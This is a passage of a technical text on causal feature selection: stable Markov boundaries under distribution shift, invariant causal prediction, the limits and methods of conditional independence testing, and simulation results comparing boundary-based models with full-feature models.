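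**No stable set can contain a removed feature.** Conditioning on a shifted child, or on one of its descendants, opens the path I → child ← target, which makes the target depend on I, the source of change.

The stable blanket predicts the target as well as all the remaining features do. It is the target's Markov boundary within those features, so the optimality argument for an unchanging distribution applies here.

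The second part assumes a form of faithfulness. This rules out the case where a set contains a shifted child but still gives stable predictions because different effects of the change happen to cancel.

The stable blanket always lies between the parents and the boundary:

parents ⊆ stable blanket ⊆ boundary.

The stable blanket contains every parent of the target, because a parent cannot be a descendant of the target's children in a graph without cycles. Its other members are all children of the target or other parents of those children, so they belong to the original boundary. The stable blanket is the whole boundary if no child shifts, and only the parents if every child shifts.

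Yu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Source Causal Feature Selection*, reach the same two limits for the most predictive invariant set. They also note that the whole boundary is invariant if no experiment manipulates a child of the target.

### A shifted spouse

A shift in a spouse is harmless if the model uses the whole boundary. The spouse's mechanism does not appear in the formula for the target given all the features, so this is covariate shift. In the infection example, suppose a high pollen count raises every patient's allergy score by 3. The prediction (F + C − A)/4 subtracts the effect of the allergy, and its expected squared error is still 0.5.

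A model that includes the child but omits the spouse is not protected in this way. Without the allergy column, the best prediction in training is (3F + 2C)/11, with an error of 0.545. When the pollen count rises, the extra coughing raises this model's estimate of infection, and its error increases to 0.843. A model based on fever alone would have a lower error of 0.667.

A subset of the boundary can therefore be less stable than the whole. If a model leaves out a spouse because its contribution looks small, or because nobody recorded it, an otherwise harmless shift in that spouse changes how the child depends on the target.

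### A changed mechanism for the target

Parents are the safest features if only other features shift, but not if the target's own mechanism changes. Suppose that both meters work properly but a common new medicine, which the table does not record, raises blood sugar by d for any given diet:

Y = X₁ + d + ε.

Diet is now a misleading guide to blood sugar, but the meters still measure it correctly. The error rises to 1 + d² for the model based on diet alone, to 1/2 + d²/4 for the model based on {X₁, X₃}, and only to 1/3 + d²/9 for the model based on the full boundary.

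The table compares four models after a shift of 2 in either the first meter or blood sugar itself. Each model keeps the weights that were best in training.

| Features in the model | Error in training | First meter reads 2 too high | Blood sugar rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Diet and second meter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Diet and both meters (the boundary) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
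| Both meters | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.56 |

The model with only the meters is the worst of the four under one kind of shift and the best under the other, so no choice of features is best for both.

In the graph, the source of change now has an arrow directly into the target, and conditioning on features cannot block it. Under faithfulness, no set of features is then invariant, so the theorem on the stable blanket excludes this case. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) also excludes direct interventions on the target.

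*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) studies a similar case in which a proxy measures the outcome and the proxy's mechanism stays the same. If only the distribution of the context changes, the result is covariate shift, but if the distribution of the outcome within each context changes, its distribution given the context and the proxy changes too. The paper examines when the stable proxy is enough to work out how the outcome has changed. In the blood sugar example, both meters would read d higher than diet predicts, which would reveal the change only to someone who could rule out that both meters had developed the same error.

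### An arrow that appears or vanishes

If an arrow vanishes, the boundary can lose members. Suppose the first meter breaks and shows random numbers unrelated to the patient. Then X₂ is no longer a child of Y, and the boundary shrinks to {X₁, X₃}. If the random numbers have the same average and variance as the old readings, the original model's error rises from 1/3 to 1. Monitoring each column separately would not reveal the fault, because the distribution of X₂ on its own is unchanged.

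If an arrow appears, the effect depends on where it points. Suppose the clinic starts to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood sugar, and the table already has a column for that drug, which used to be unrelated to everything else. There are three possibilities:

- If the drug affects neither blood sugar nor the meters, the old model is exactly as accurate as before. A better one is now available, because the prescription has joined the boundary as a child.
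- If a patient's earlier prescriptions lower blood sugar, the target's mechanism has changed and the old model is wrong.
- If the drug interferes with a meter, that meter is a shifted child.

In the first case, the set of variables in the boundary changes, but the target's distribution given the old set does not. The miscalibrated meter is the reverse case.

Experiments often remove arrows by setting variables to chosen values. Yu, Liu and colleagues consider several datasets from experiments that manipulate different features but never the target. They prove that the union of the datasets' boundaries is the original boundary if every manipulated feature is left alone in at least one dataset. For example, if one clinic's first meter is broken and another's second meter is broken, the boundaries are {X₁, X₃} and {X₁, X₂}, whose union contains all three features.

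This combined set is the right boundary for a clinic where both meters work, but it is unsafe at either of the other two clinics. Yu, Liu and colleagues therefore search the set for a subset that is equally informative about the target in every dataset. To save time, they compare only how much information each feature carries on its own. This check would miss a badly calibrated meter, because adding a constant to every reading does not change how informative the readings are.

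Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper (2021), in *Causal Markov Boundaries*, study the effect of assigning a medical treatment by experiment rather than by doctors' choice. They consider only features recorded before treatment. The experiment cuts the arrows into the treatment, which can remove members from the outcome's boundary but cannot add any. With hidden common causes, knowing the boundary's members may not be enough to predict the outcome. In one of their graphs, the boundary after the intervention consists of the treatment and two other features, but no amount of ordinary patient data can determine the outcome's post-intervention distribution given all three.

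### Finding invariant sets from several environments

To find the stable blanket, one needs to know the causal graph and which children will shift. Without this knowledge, one can look for sets of features that have given the same predictions in several environments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method of this kind to find the direct causes of a target. If no environment changes the target's own mechanism, the target's distribution given all its parents is the same everywhere. The method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

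1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test at level α whether the target has the same distribution given that set in all the environments.
3. Report the features that belong to every set that passes.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature in the output is a parent of the target. The true set of parents fails its test with probability at most α. When it passes, the output contains only parents, because a feature must belong to every passing set to be in the output. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so it needs no correction for the number of sets tested.

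For linear models, Peters and colleagues offer a fast approximate test. It fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The method does not require anyone to know which features differ between environments, or how. But the environments have to meet three conditions:

- They must not change the target's own mechanism.
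- The way of dividing the data into environments must not depend on the target or its effects. Dividing patients by hospital may be acceptable, but dividing them by diagnosis is not.
- They must differ enough to rule out the wrong sets. With only one environment, every set passes, including the empty set, and the output is empty.

Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal noise, certain environments are sufficient to identify all the parents. One way is to intervene on each feature separately, as long as the intervention does not simply set the feature to its usual average. Another is to add a single environment that changes the noise in all the features at once, by random amounts. Intervening on just one parent is almost always enough in graphs where every other parent directly affects it and it affects none of them.

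The blood sugar example shows how much depends on the environments. The table assumes that every test gives the right answer. "Normal" means the original clinic, and the diet change raises the average of X₁.

| Environments in the data | Invariant sets | Output of invariant causal prediction | Most predictive invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | All eight sets | Nothing | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
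| Normal; first meter miscalibrated | ∅, {X₁}, {X₃}, {X₁, X₃} | Nothing | {X₁, X₃} |
| Normal; change of diet | All four sets that contain X₁ | X₁ | {X₁, X₂, X₃} |
| All three | {X₁}, {X₁, X₃} | X₁ | {X₁, X₃} |

Using data from the clinic with the faulty meter, we can identify the stable blanket but not the cause. The fault does not affect anyone's blood sugar, so even the empty set is invariant. Yu, Liu and colleagues describe the parents as the minimal invariant set, but here the minimal invariant set is empty.

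The change of diet has the opposite result, because it identifies diet as the cause but leaves the full boundary as the most predictive invariant set, which will fail as soon as a meter goes wrong. Finding stable predictors requires environments in which the unstable ones have already shifted. Pfister and colleagues state this condition as a requirement that whenever the target depends on a source of change given some set of predictors, the target's average given that set must differ between at least two of the observed environments.

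The search also takes a lot of computation, because twenty features have about a million subsets and forty have about a trillion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or discarding unpromising features beforehand.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in every environment. This holds even with only two environments and with all the variances and covariances known exactly. Unless P = NP, every algorithm for this problem takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. By contrast, ordinary least squares needs only one matrix calculation per environment.

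Relying on an invariant set can also be more cautious than necessary. Gu and colleagues give the example of distinguishing cows from camels in photographs. The background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because its reliability varies. This is the best choice if the background never matches in a new environment, but it may discard useful information if the background matches more than half the time.

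Christiansen and colleagues make the same point about worst-case error. A model based on the direct causes minimizes it if interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily strong, but not always if their strength is limited. For the meters, suppose we know that only the first will shift, and by at most 3 in either direction. The linear model with the lowest worst-case error then gives the first meter a weight of 1/21, and diet and the second meter 10/21 each. Its worst-case error is 0.476, slightly lower than the stable blanket's 0.5.

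Ordinary least squares gives exactly these weights if half of the training data come from a clinic with I = 3 and half from one with I = −3. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, least squares gives less and less weight to features outside the stable blanket as the shifts between training environments grow. But even a small weight on those features can cause large errors if the shift at a new clinic is much larger than those in training. With the weights above, the model predicts worse than one that uses only the stable blanket once |c| exceeds about 4.4.

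Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalises a feature more heavily the more including it makes predictions vary between environments. With no penalty, the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. With a strong enough penalty, and under further conditions, it uses only the invariant features.

All these methods depend on information that the boundary does not provide. In data from the original clinic alone, swapping the two meters' columns would not change the joint distribution. If the second meter goes wrong instead of the first, the stable blanket is {X₁, X₂}, and the model based on {X₁, X₃} has an error of 1/2 + c²/4, larger than the full boundary's for every value of c. The boundary in training is {X₁, X₂, X₃} in either case, so it cannot show which meter will fail.

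## Proofs about what conditional independence tests can guarantee

The proofs that Grow-Shrink and IAMB find the Markov boundary assume that every conditional independence test gives the right answer. Real tests can reject independence when it holds or fail to reject it when it doesn't. A test's level is the highest rate of the first error that it permits, usually 5%. Its power is the rate at which it rejects independence when independence fails.

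Finding a Markov boundary with conditional independence tests requires both a valid level and power. Including a feature relies on a rejection, which is trustworthy only if the test has a valid level. Treating all the other features as redundant relies on tests that did not reject, and these mean little without power. Invariant causal prediction also needs a valid level. Shah and Peters (2018) point out in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that the method's test of invariance is a test of conditional independence between the target and the environment label, given the chosen features.

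### A conditioning variable with few values

Suppose A records whether a patient has yellow fingers, B whether the patient has lung cancer, and C whether the patient smokes. To test A ⊥ B | C, one can shuffle the yellow-finger column among the smokers and, separately, among the non-smokers. If A and B are conditionally independent given C, every shuffled table is as probable as the real one. One then measures the association between A and B in the real table and in 999 shuffled tables, and rejects conditional independence if the real value is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values. This test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time, for any distribution and any sample size.

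Now suppose C is the exact concentration of carbon monoxide in the patient's breath. No two patients have the same value, so each group contains one patient and there is nothing to shuffle. Any test has to compare patients with similar values of C instead, which works only if the distribution of A and B changes little between those values.

### The impossibility theorem

Shah and Peters proved that every conditional independence test needs an assumption of this kind. If a test falsely rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which A ⊥ B | C, then it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which A and B are dependent given C. It therefore detects dependence no better than rejecting at random with probability α.

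The theorem holds at every sample size, even if all the variables lie within known limits. Only C has to be continuous. A and B can be discrete, so the theorem also covers comparisons between environments.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example. Let C, A′ and B′ be independent standard normal variables, let C₃₀ be the thirtieth decimal digit of C, and let

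A = C₃₀ + A′ and B = C₃₀ + B′.

A and B are independent given C, even though their correlation is 0.89 and C looks irrelevant to both. C determines C₃₀, and once C₃₀ is known, A and B vary only through their independent noise terms.

In a second case, a random digit unrelated to C takes the place of C₃₀, which makes A and B dependent given C. A test that uses only the first 29 decimals of C rejects at practically the same rate in both cases. If it has power in the second case, it has too many false rejections in the first. A test that also used the thirtieth decimal would have the same problem with the thirty-first.

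The general proof turns this into a recipe that works against any test:

1. Take any continuous distribution Q in which A and B are dependent given C.
2. Write A and C in binary, cut both off after many digits, and append the digits of A to those of C. This barely changes C, but anyone who knows the new C can now work out A.
3. Add noise that is too small to obscure the appended digits. The result is a continuous distribution P in which A ⊥ B | C, because C already contains everything in A except the noise.
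4. Samples from P are almost identical to samples from Q, so the test rejects almost equally often under both. If its rate of false rejections under P is at most α, its power under Q cannot exceed α.

Step 4 needs extra care if tiny changes in the data can alter the test's result. Shah and Peters handle this case by considering many ways to hide the digits and showing that at least one works.

Larger samples do not remove the problem. For any one distribution, a test's false rejection rate may eventually fall to 5%, but at every sample size it is still higher for some other distributions. The problem remains even when a dependent distribution is not close to any conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters construct a dependent distribution that differs from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. But the event depends on which conditionally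 independent distribution is being compared, and a single test has to guard against all of them at once.

### The generalised covariance measure

Anyone who tests conditional independence with a continuous C therefore has to assume something about how A and B depend on it. Shah and Peters proposed a test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), whose main assumption is that one can predict A and B from C reasonably well. Let

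m_A(c) = E[A | C = c] and m_B(c) = E[B | C = c],

and let m̂_A and m̂_B be estimates of these functions from any regression method. For each of the n cases, multiply the two residuals:

Rᵢ = (aᵢ − m̂_A(cᵢ)) × (bᵢ − m̂_B(cᵢ)).

With R̄ as the average of these products, the test statistic is

T = √n × R̄ / √((1/n) ΣRᵢ² − R̄²).

When conditional independence holds, the true residuals are uncorrelated, and T is approximately standard normal if the regressions are accurate enough. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects conditional independence when |T| exceeds 1.96.

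Unlike the usual test of partial correlation, GCM has a denominator that allows for both residuals tending to be large at the same time. Suppose A = C × N₁ and B = C × N₂, where C, N₁ and N₂ are independent and standard normal. Then A ⊥ B | C, but both residuals tend to be large when C is far from zero. In large samples, the usual test therefore falsely rejects conditional independence about 26% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

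"Accurate enough" has a precise meaning. The product of the two regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, so it is enough for each to shrink faster than 1/√n. The requirement is this mild because the errors shift T mainly through their product, by roughly

√n × average of (m_A(cᵢ) − m̂_A(cᵢ)) × (m_B(cᵢ) − m̂_B(cᵢ))

when the residuals have variance 1. If one regression is perfect, the shift is zero however poor the other is.

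In the worst case, the two regressions make the same mistakes, and collecting more data then raises the rate of false rejections unless the regressions also improve. Suppose both have a typical error of 0.1. With 1,000 cases, T shifts by about 0.3, and the rate of false rejections rises from 5% to about 6%. With 100,000 cases and the same errors, T shifts by about 3, and the rate rises to almost 90%.

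GCM can detect dependence only if the covariance of A and B given C, averaged over C, differs from zero. If A and B are positively related for some values of C and negatively related for others, these covariances can cancel. Shah and Peters suggest applying the test to several transformations of A and B, chosen without looking at the data, and using the largest |T| with a higher threshold. A weighted version of GCM gives some values of C more weight than others.

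### The kernel-based test

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) takes this idea further by checking a very large family of transformations together. He and colleagues derive it from the fact that A ⊥ B | C holds exactly when

E[w(C) × (u(A) − E[u(A) | C]) × (v(B) − E[v(B) | C])] = 0

for all functions u, v and w with finite variance. GCM checks only u(A) = A, v(B) = B and w(C) = 1.

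A kernel makes it possible to check many functions without listing them. It is a measure of similarity, k(a, a′), that equals the inner product of φ(a) and φ(a′), where φ(a) is a list of transformations of a that can be infinitely long. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. Let μ_A(c) be the average of φ_A(A) among cases with C = c, and let r_A = φ_A(A) − μ_A(C) be the residual. Define μ_B and r_B in the same way. Then

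KCI = E[k_C(C, C′) × ⟨r_A, r_A′⟩ × ⟨r_B, r_B′⟩],

where the primes mark a second, independent case, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and k_C is a kernel on C. With Gaussian kernels, KCI is zero exactly when A ⊥ B | C. With k_C = 1 and no transformations of A or B, it is the square of the average covariance that GCM looks for.

In practice, one estimates μ_A and μ_B by regression, averages the product over all pairs of cases, and rejects if the result exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues prove that if μ_A and μ_B were known exactly, a simple threshold would give a valid level at every sample size and power that approaches 100% as the sample grows. For this kind of test, the difficulty identified by the impossibility theorem therefore comes entirely from estimating the two regressions. The simple threshold is very cautious, though. With Gaussian kernels and a 5% level, it takes more than 3,000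 cases to fall below 1, the largest possible value of KCI.

### Why ordinary tests reject too often

Few real datasets hide information in a thirtieth decimal, yet tests of conditional independence often reject too much. He and colleagues trace this to ordinary regression errors. Write Δ_A(c) and Δ_B(c) for the errors in the estimates of μ_A(c) and μ_B(c). When A ⊥ B | C, the estimate of KCI should be zero on average. With regressions fitted on separate data, its average is instead

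E[k_C(C, C′) × ⟨Δ_A(C), Δ_A(C′)⟩ × ⟨Δ_B(C), Δ_B(C′)⟩].

This quantity does not depend on the number of test cases, n, but the threshold for rejection shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the regressions stay the same while n grows, a false rejection eventually becomes almost certain. The level stays valid only if the bias shrinks faster than 1/n, and He and colleagues find a similar condition for part of the variance. Fitting the regressions on separate data does not solve the problem, because both errors are usually smooth functions of the same C, so they tend to rise and fall together.

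The choice of k_C creates a second difficulty. He and colleagues simulated

A = cos(C) + 0.1 r₁ and B = exp(C) + 0.1 r₂,

where C, r₁ and r₂ are standard normal. In the dependent version, the correlation between r₁ and r₂ is sin(βC), so it alternates between positive and negative as C changes and averages to zero. GCM cannot detect it. KCI can, but only with a suitable lengthscale. Their formula implies that for β = 3, KCI is largest at a lengthscale of about 0.35 and some 300 times smaller at a lengthscale of 3. Earlier work had reused the kernel from the regressions as k_C, but the best lengthscale for predicting A or B may be quite different from the best one for finding dependence between their residuals.

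He and colleagues therefore choose k_C to maximise an estimate of the test's power on the training data. In their simulation, the test then missed far fewer dependences. But the procedure can select a kernel that picks up the shared regression errors. With 200 training cases, false rejections rose sharply over a range of lengthscales that maximising power tends to favour, but they stayed under control at every lengthscale with 1,000 cases.

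In another simulation, C had three coordinates, and the regressions and the test each used 200 cases. When A, B and the correlation between their residuals all depended on the same coordinate, the test with the kernel chosen for power falsely rejected 21% of the time and missed no real dependence. When each depended on a different coordinate, it falsely rejected 10% of the time and missed 8% of real dependences. Choosing the kernel for power sometimes did harm, but in the shared-coordinate case it slightly reduced false rejections, probably because it gave less weight to the two irrelevant coordinates.

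He and colleagues also repeated a published test of whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps predict age once the rest of the photograph is known. With a network already trained on other images, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggests that no single region is essential. With the same network trained from scratch, predictions of age were less accurate and the p-values fell for every region. An analyst could easily have mistaken this effect of a worse regression for evidence that each region helps predict age.

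### When the law of A given C is known

The impossibility theorem does not apply under the model-X assumption, which is that the distribution of A given C is known. For each case, one can then draw a new value of A from this distribution, using that case's C, and repeat this to make, say, 999 artificial columns. If A ⊥ B | C, the real column is statistically indistinguishable from the artificial ones. Comparing them as in the shuffling test therefore again gives a valid level at any sample size, whatever the relationship between B and C.

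In the thirtieth-decimal example, the known distribution of A given C is normal, centered at C₃₀. The artificial columns would be as strongly correlated with B as the real one, so the test would not wrongly reject conditional independence.

The drawback is that somebody has to know this distribution. An experimenter who assigned A at random knows it, and someone who audits a model on inputs they created may know it too. Finding a Markov boundary this way would require the distribution of each candidate feature given the features in the conditioning set. Unlabelled cases can help to estimate that distribution because it does not involve the target.

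The guarantee is weaker when the distribution is estimated. He and colleagues cite a result that this raises the false rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose A is normal with variance 1 given C, and the assumed mean is off by 0.01 in each of 1,000 cases. The bound for the whole column is then 13 percentage points. If the mean is off by 0.1, the bound is 89 points. These are worst cases, but they show that small errors in the assumed distribution can greatly weaken the guarantee.

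In *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that one such test needs its error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which is impossible even in a simple linear regression. Their method trains one network to generate A from C and another to generate B from C. It compares the real cases with artificial ones in which A and B are independent given C by construction. Only the product of the two networks' errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, much as with GCM. The method sets no explicit limit on the number of variables in C, as long as the networks are accurate enough.

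### Many conditioning variables

Conditioning on several discrete variables raises the same difficulty as conditioning on a continuous one. Ten binary variables make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so 1,000 cases average fewer than one per cell. If all cells are equally likely, about 38% of the cases are alone in their cell and contribute nothing to the test. A test that shuffles values within cells still has a valid level, but it has little power.

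Tests that make stronger assumptions lose less power as conditioning variables are added. For continuous data, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes Fisher's z as the most widely used test based on partial correlation. The test multiplies a transformed partial correlation by √(n − d − 3), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of conditioning variables. With 50 cases and a partial correlation of 0.3, its power is about 56% when d is 0 and 36% when d is 20. But it treats zero partial correlation as conditional independence, which is correct for jointly normal variables and not in general. *MixCIT* (Gao, Gan and Ghosal, 2026) reports that in simulations with non-linear relationships, Fisher's z falsely rejected conditional independence between 38% and 55% of the time.

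GCM does not assume linearity, but its regressions become harder as d grows. If the two conditional means are known only to be smooth, Shah and Peters's condition requires at least one of them to have about d/2 derivatives, or about ten for a conditioning set of 20 features. Other structure can replace smoothness, such as a linear relationship that involves only a few of the features. When C is a text or an image, researchers usually condition on an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes to represent it, and this adds another source of error.

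### Mixed numbers and categories

*Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) develops a test for continuous data. Conditional mutual information measures how much information A adds about B once C is known, and is zero exactly when A ⊥ B | C. The test estimates it from the distances between cases, and sets the threshold for rejecting independence by shuffling A only among cases with nearby values of C. Many tables, however, contain both numbers, such as age, and unordered categories, such as blood group.

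Categories have no natural distances between them, so a common solution is to give each category its own 0/1 column. Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023) show in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* how this can hide dependence. If the numerical columns run from 0 to 1, no two cases are more than 1 apart. For a case in a rare category, the search for k nearest neighbours can reach distance 1, where every case in the table counts as a neighbour, so the case contributes exactly zero to the estimate. Popescu and colleagues instead treat cases in different categories as infinitely far apart.

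Gao and colleagues use the same rule in their test, MixCIT. For each case, the test finds two groups of neighbours, one similar in C and one similar in both C and A. Each neighbour must match the case exactly on every category involved. The test then compares how similar the values of B are within the two groups. If A ⊥ B | C, matching on A as well makes no difference on average. Neighbours with slightly different numerical values introduce a bias, which the test reduces by fitting a local polynomial in each group.

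The table gives results from their simulations with 5,000 cases and a nominal level of 5%. Each cell shows the rate of false rejections, then the power. "Nearest-neighbour" is a test based on conditional mutual information.

| Data | MixCIT | KCI | Nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All continuous, linear | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 0.95 |
| All continuous, non-linear | 0.00 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.83 |
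| A discrete, linear | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.58 |
| A discrete, non-linear | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.95 |
| C discrete, linear | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.96 |
| C discrete, non-linear | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 1.00 |

For discrete A and non-linear relationships, KCI's false rejection rate rose from 4% with 1,000 cases to 15% with 5,000. Gao and colleagues suspect unstable kernel settings. According to He and colleagues' analysis, regressions that improved too slowly would also produce such a rise. MixCIT was too conservative, which somewhat reduced its power in smaller samples. With 1,000 cases, it detected 75% of non-linear dependences among continuous variables, while KCI detected all of them.

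In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues tested what can happen when software codes unordered categories as numbers. They gave each category its own effect, unrelated to the order of the codes. KCI smooths across neighbouring codes as if their categories were similar. As the effects grew, its false rejection rate rose from 8% to 100% in the linear version and 96% in the non-linear one. MixCIT made no false rejections and had power of at least 96%.

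These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because MixCIT's guarantee holds only in large samples and requires smooth relationships whenever A or C has a continuous part. Exact matching needs many cases in every combination of categories, so it would also fail with ten binary conditioning variables.

### Turning numbers into categories

Analysts often divide continuous variables into bins so that they can use tests for categorical data. The effect depends on which variable they bin. Binning A or B can reduce the test's power but cannot create a false dependence, because if A ⊥ B | C, then any function of A is also independent of B given C.

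Binning C can make A and B dependent given the bins even when they are independent given C. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) and its follow-up, *A Sample Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025), point out that ordinary tests applied to binned data test the binned variables rather than the original ones. Suppose A = C + ε₁ and B = C + ε₂, where C and the noise terms are independent and standard normal. Then A ⊥ B | C, but C still varies within each bin and moves A and B together. The average correlation within bins is 0.27 with two equally full bins, 0.12 with four and 0.04 with ten. With 1,000 cases, a correlation test at the 5% level wrongly rejects independence almost always with two or four bins, and about a quarter of the time with ten. With 10,000 cases, even ten bins are too few to prevent frequent false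 rejections.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what data the model will receive. If a hospital records only whether a patient smokes, yellow fingers carry extra information about lung cancer, so they belong to the boundary of the recorded data. If the model will receive the exact number of cigarettes and the analyst used bins only for testing, the test wrongly adds yellow fingers to the boundary. The 2024 paper offers a test of conditional independence between the original variables that estimates their covariance from the binned data.

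### From single tests to a whole boundary

Even a test with a valid level produces false rejections when an algorithm runs it many times. If the algorithm tests 200 redundant features once each at the 5% level, about ten will appear to belong to the boundary. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. But a test that would detect a dependence 80% of the time without the correction then detects it only about 20% of the time.

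Averin and colleagues report that most software for learning causal graphs makes no such correction and treats the level as a setting to tune. They suggest controlling the expected share of false findings instead, with a procedure that allows for dependence between the tests. A version of IAMB controls this share. Corrections of this kind do not protect against missed members, and one missed member can lead an algorithm to keep the wrong features, as in the infection example.

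In *Practical Markov Boundary Learning without Strong Assumptions*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues replace the series of tests with a single measure of prediction. They prove that the boundary predicts kernel-defined transformations of the target as well as all the features do. Their algorithm therefore looks for a small set of features with low prediction error on held-out data. In principle, this can handle cases like the two coins, where neither feature is informative alone. But the proof is about exact quantities, which the algorithm has to estimate by regression from a finite sample.

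## Simulations in which the causal graph is known

Researchers who simulate data specify the causal graph themselves, so they know the true Markov boundary of the target. They can train a model on exactly those features and compare it with one that uses all the features or the features an algorithm selected. They can also decide which mechanisms change between training and test.

### The true boundary without a shift

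Wan and colleagues simulated 3,450 prediction tasks, called SCM3K, to measure how much the boundary helps. Each task has 1,000 cases and between 40 and 1,000 features. In tasks with up to 100 features, an arrow joins any two variables with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4. In larger tasks, the probability is 0.01 to 0.04. The equations belong to six families: linear and additive models, each with normal or non-normal noise; a model that distorts the sum of effects and noise; and one in which the amount of noise varies between cases.

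In naive simulations, variables later in the causal order tend to have larger variances, so an algorithm can guess the order from the variances alone. Wan and colleagues standardised every variable to remove this clue.

Six regressors were trained on each task, once with all the features and once with only the true Markov boundary, and their root mean squared errors on test data were compared.

| Regressor | Type | Median error reduction from using the true boundary |
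|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Linear regression that shrinks all coefficients | 35% |
| MLP | Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | Neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | Neural network pre-trained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | Ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | Linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero | 2% |

LASSO and XGBoost gain little because they already select features during training. TabPFN and TabICL process a whole table at once and predict without further fitting. Although they were pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, they lose accuracy when most of the columns are redundant.

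The gains were small in tables with fewer than 200 features and in dense graphs, where the boundary can contain most of the features. Considered separately, the share of redundant features and the choice of regressor each explained about 22% of the variation in the gain, while the family of equations explained about 1%.

The earlier formula for the estimation error of least squares, σ²p/(n − p − 1), shows why width matters so much. With n training cases and a noise variance of σ², a boundary of k features beats a full table of F features by

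σ²F/(n − F − 1) − σ²k/(n − k − 1).

For 1,000 cases, 200 features, a boundary of 20 and a noise variance of 1, this is 200/799 − 20/979, or about 0.23. The simpler approximation σ²(F − k)/n gives only 0.18, because it leaves out the added difficulty of separating the features' effects as the number of features approaches the number of cases.

In this example, using only the features in the boundary lowers the root mean squared error from 1.118 to 1.010, or about 10%. With the same boundary, the reduction would be 22% in a table of 400 features and 55% in one of 800. The formula no longer applies at 1,000 features, and it does not hold exactly for regressors that limit their coefficients.

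SCM3K uses the same graph for training and test data and does not simulate a shift. Its results therefore measure how much a model benefits from having fewer irrelevant columns to learn from, and provide no evidence that using the Markov boundary protects a model when the distribution changes.

### Boundaries that algorithms estimate

Outside a simulation, researchers must first find the Markov boundary. Wan and colleagues tried Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB, which both rely on conditional independence tests, and GES, which searches for the whole causal graph that best fits the data. They then trained the regressors on the features each algorithm selected.

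In the table, precision is the share of selected features that belong to the boundary, and recall is the share of the boundary that the algorithm selected. F1 combines the two and equals 1 for perfect recovery. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks in which the selected features predicted better than all the features together.

| Features | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | Runs completed | Ridge wins | XGBoost wins | TabPFN wins |
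|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 0.826 | 0.330 | 0.438 | 98.9% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.844 | 0.691 | 0.737 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.764 | 0.432 | 0.523 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 25.3% | 5.0% |
| 80 | GES | 0.824 | 0.138 | 0.214 | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 80 | Grow-Shrink | 0.820 | 0.585 | 0.652 | 100.0% | 58.7% | 51.7% | 22.2% |
| 80 | HITON-MB | 0.734 | 0.287 | 0.392 | 97.8% | 5.2% | 28.6% | 0.0% |
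| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.570 | 0.752 | 0.633 | 100.0% | 98.9% | 77.9% | 37.4% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.818 | 0.485 | 0.588 | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 1.1% |

GES completed no runs at 100 features. Wan and colleagues put the limit for the other two algorithms at about 200 features, which is where the true boundary starts to help substantially. They attribute this limit to the number of possible tests, which grows steeply with the number of features. But at 200 features both algorithms took only about eight seconds per task and completed nearly every run, so the published timings do not show them reaching that limit.

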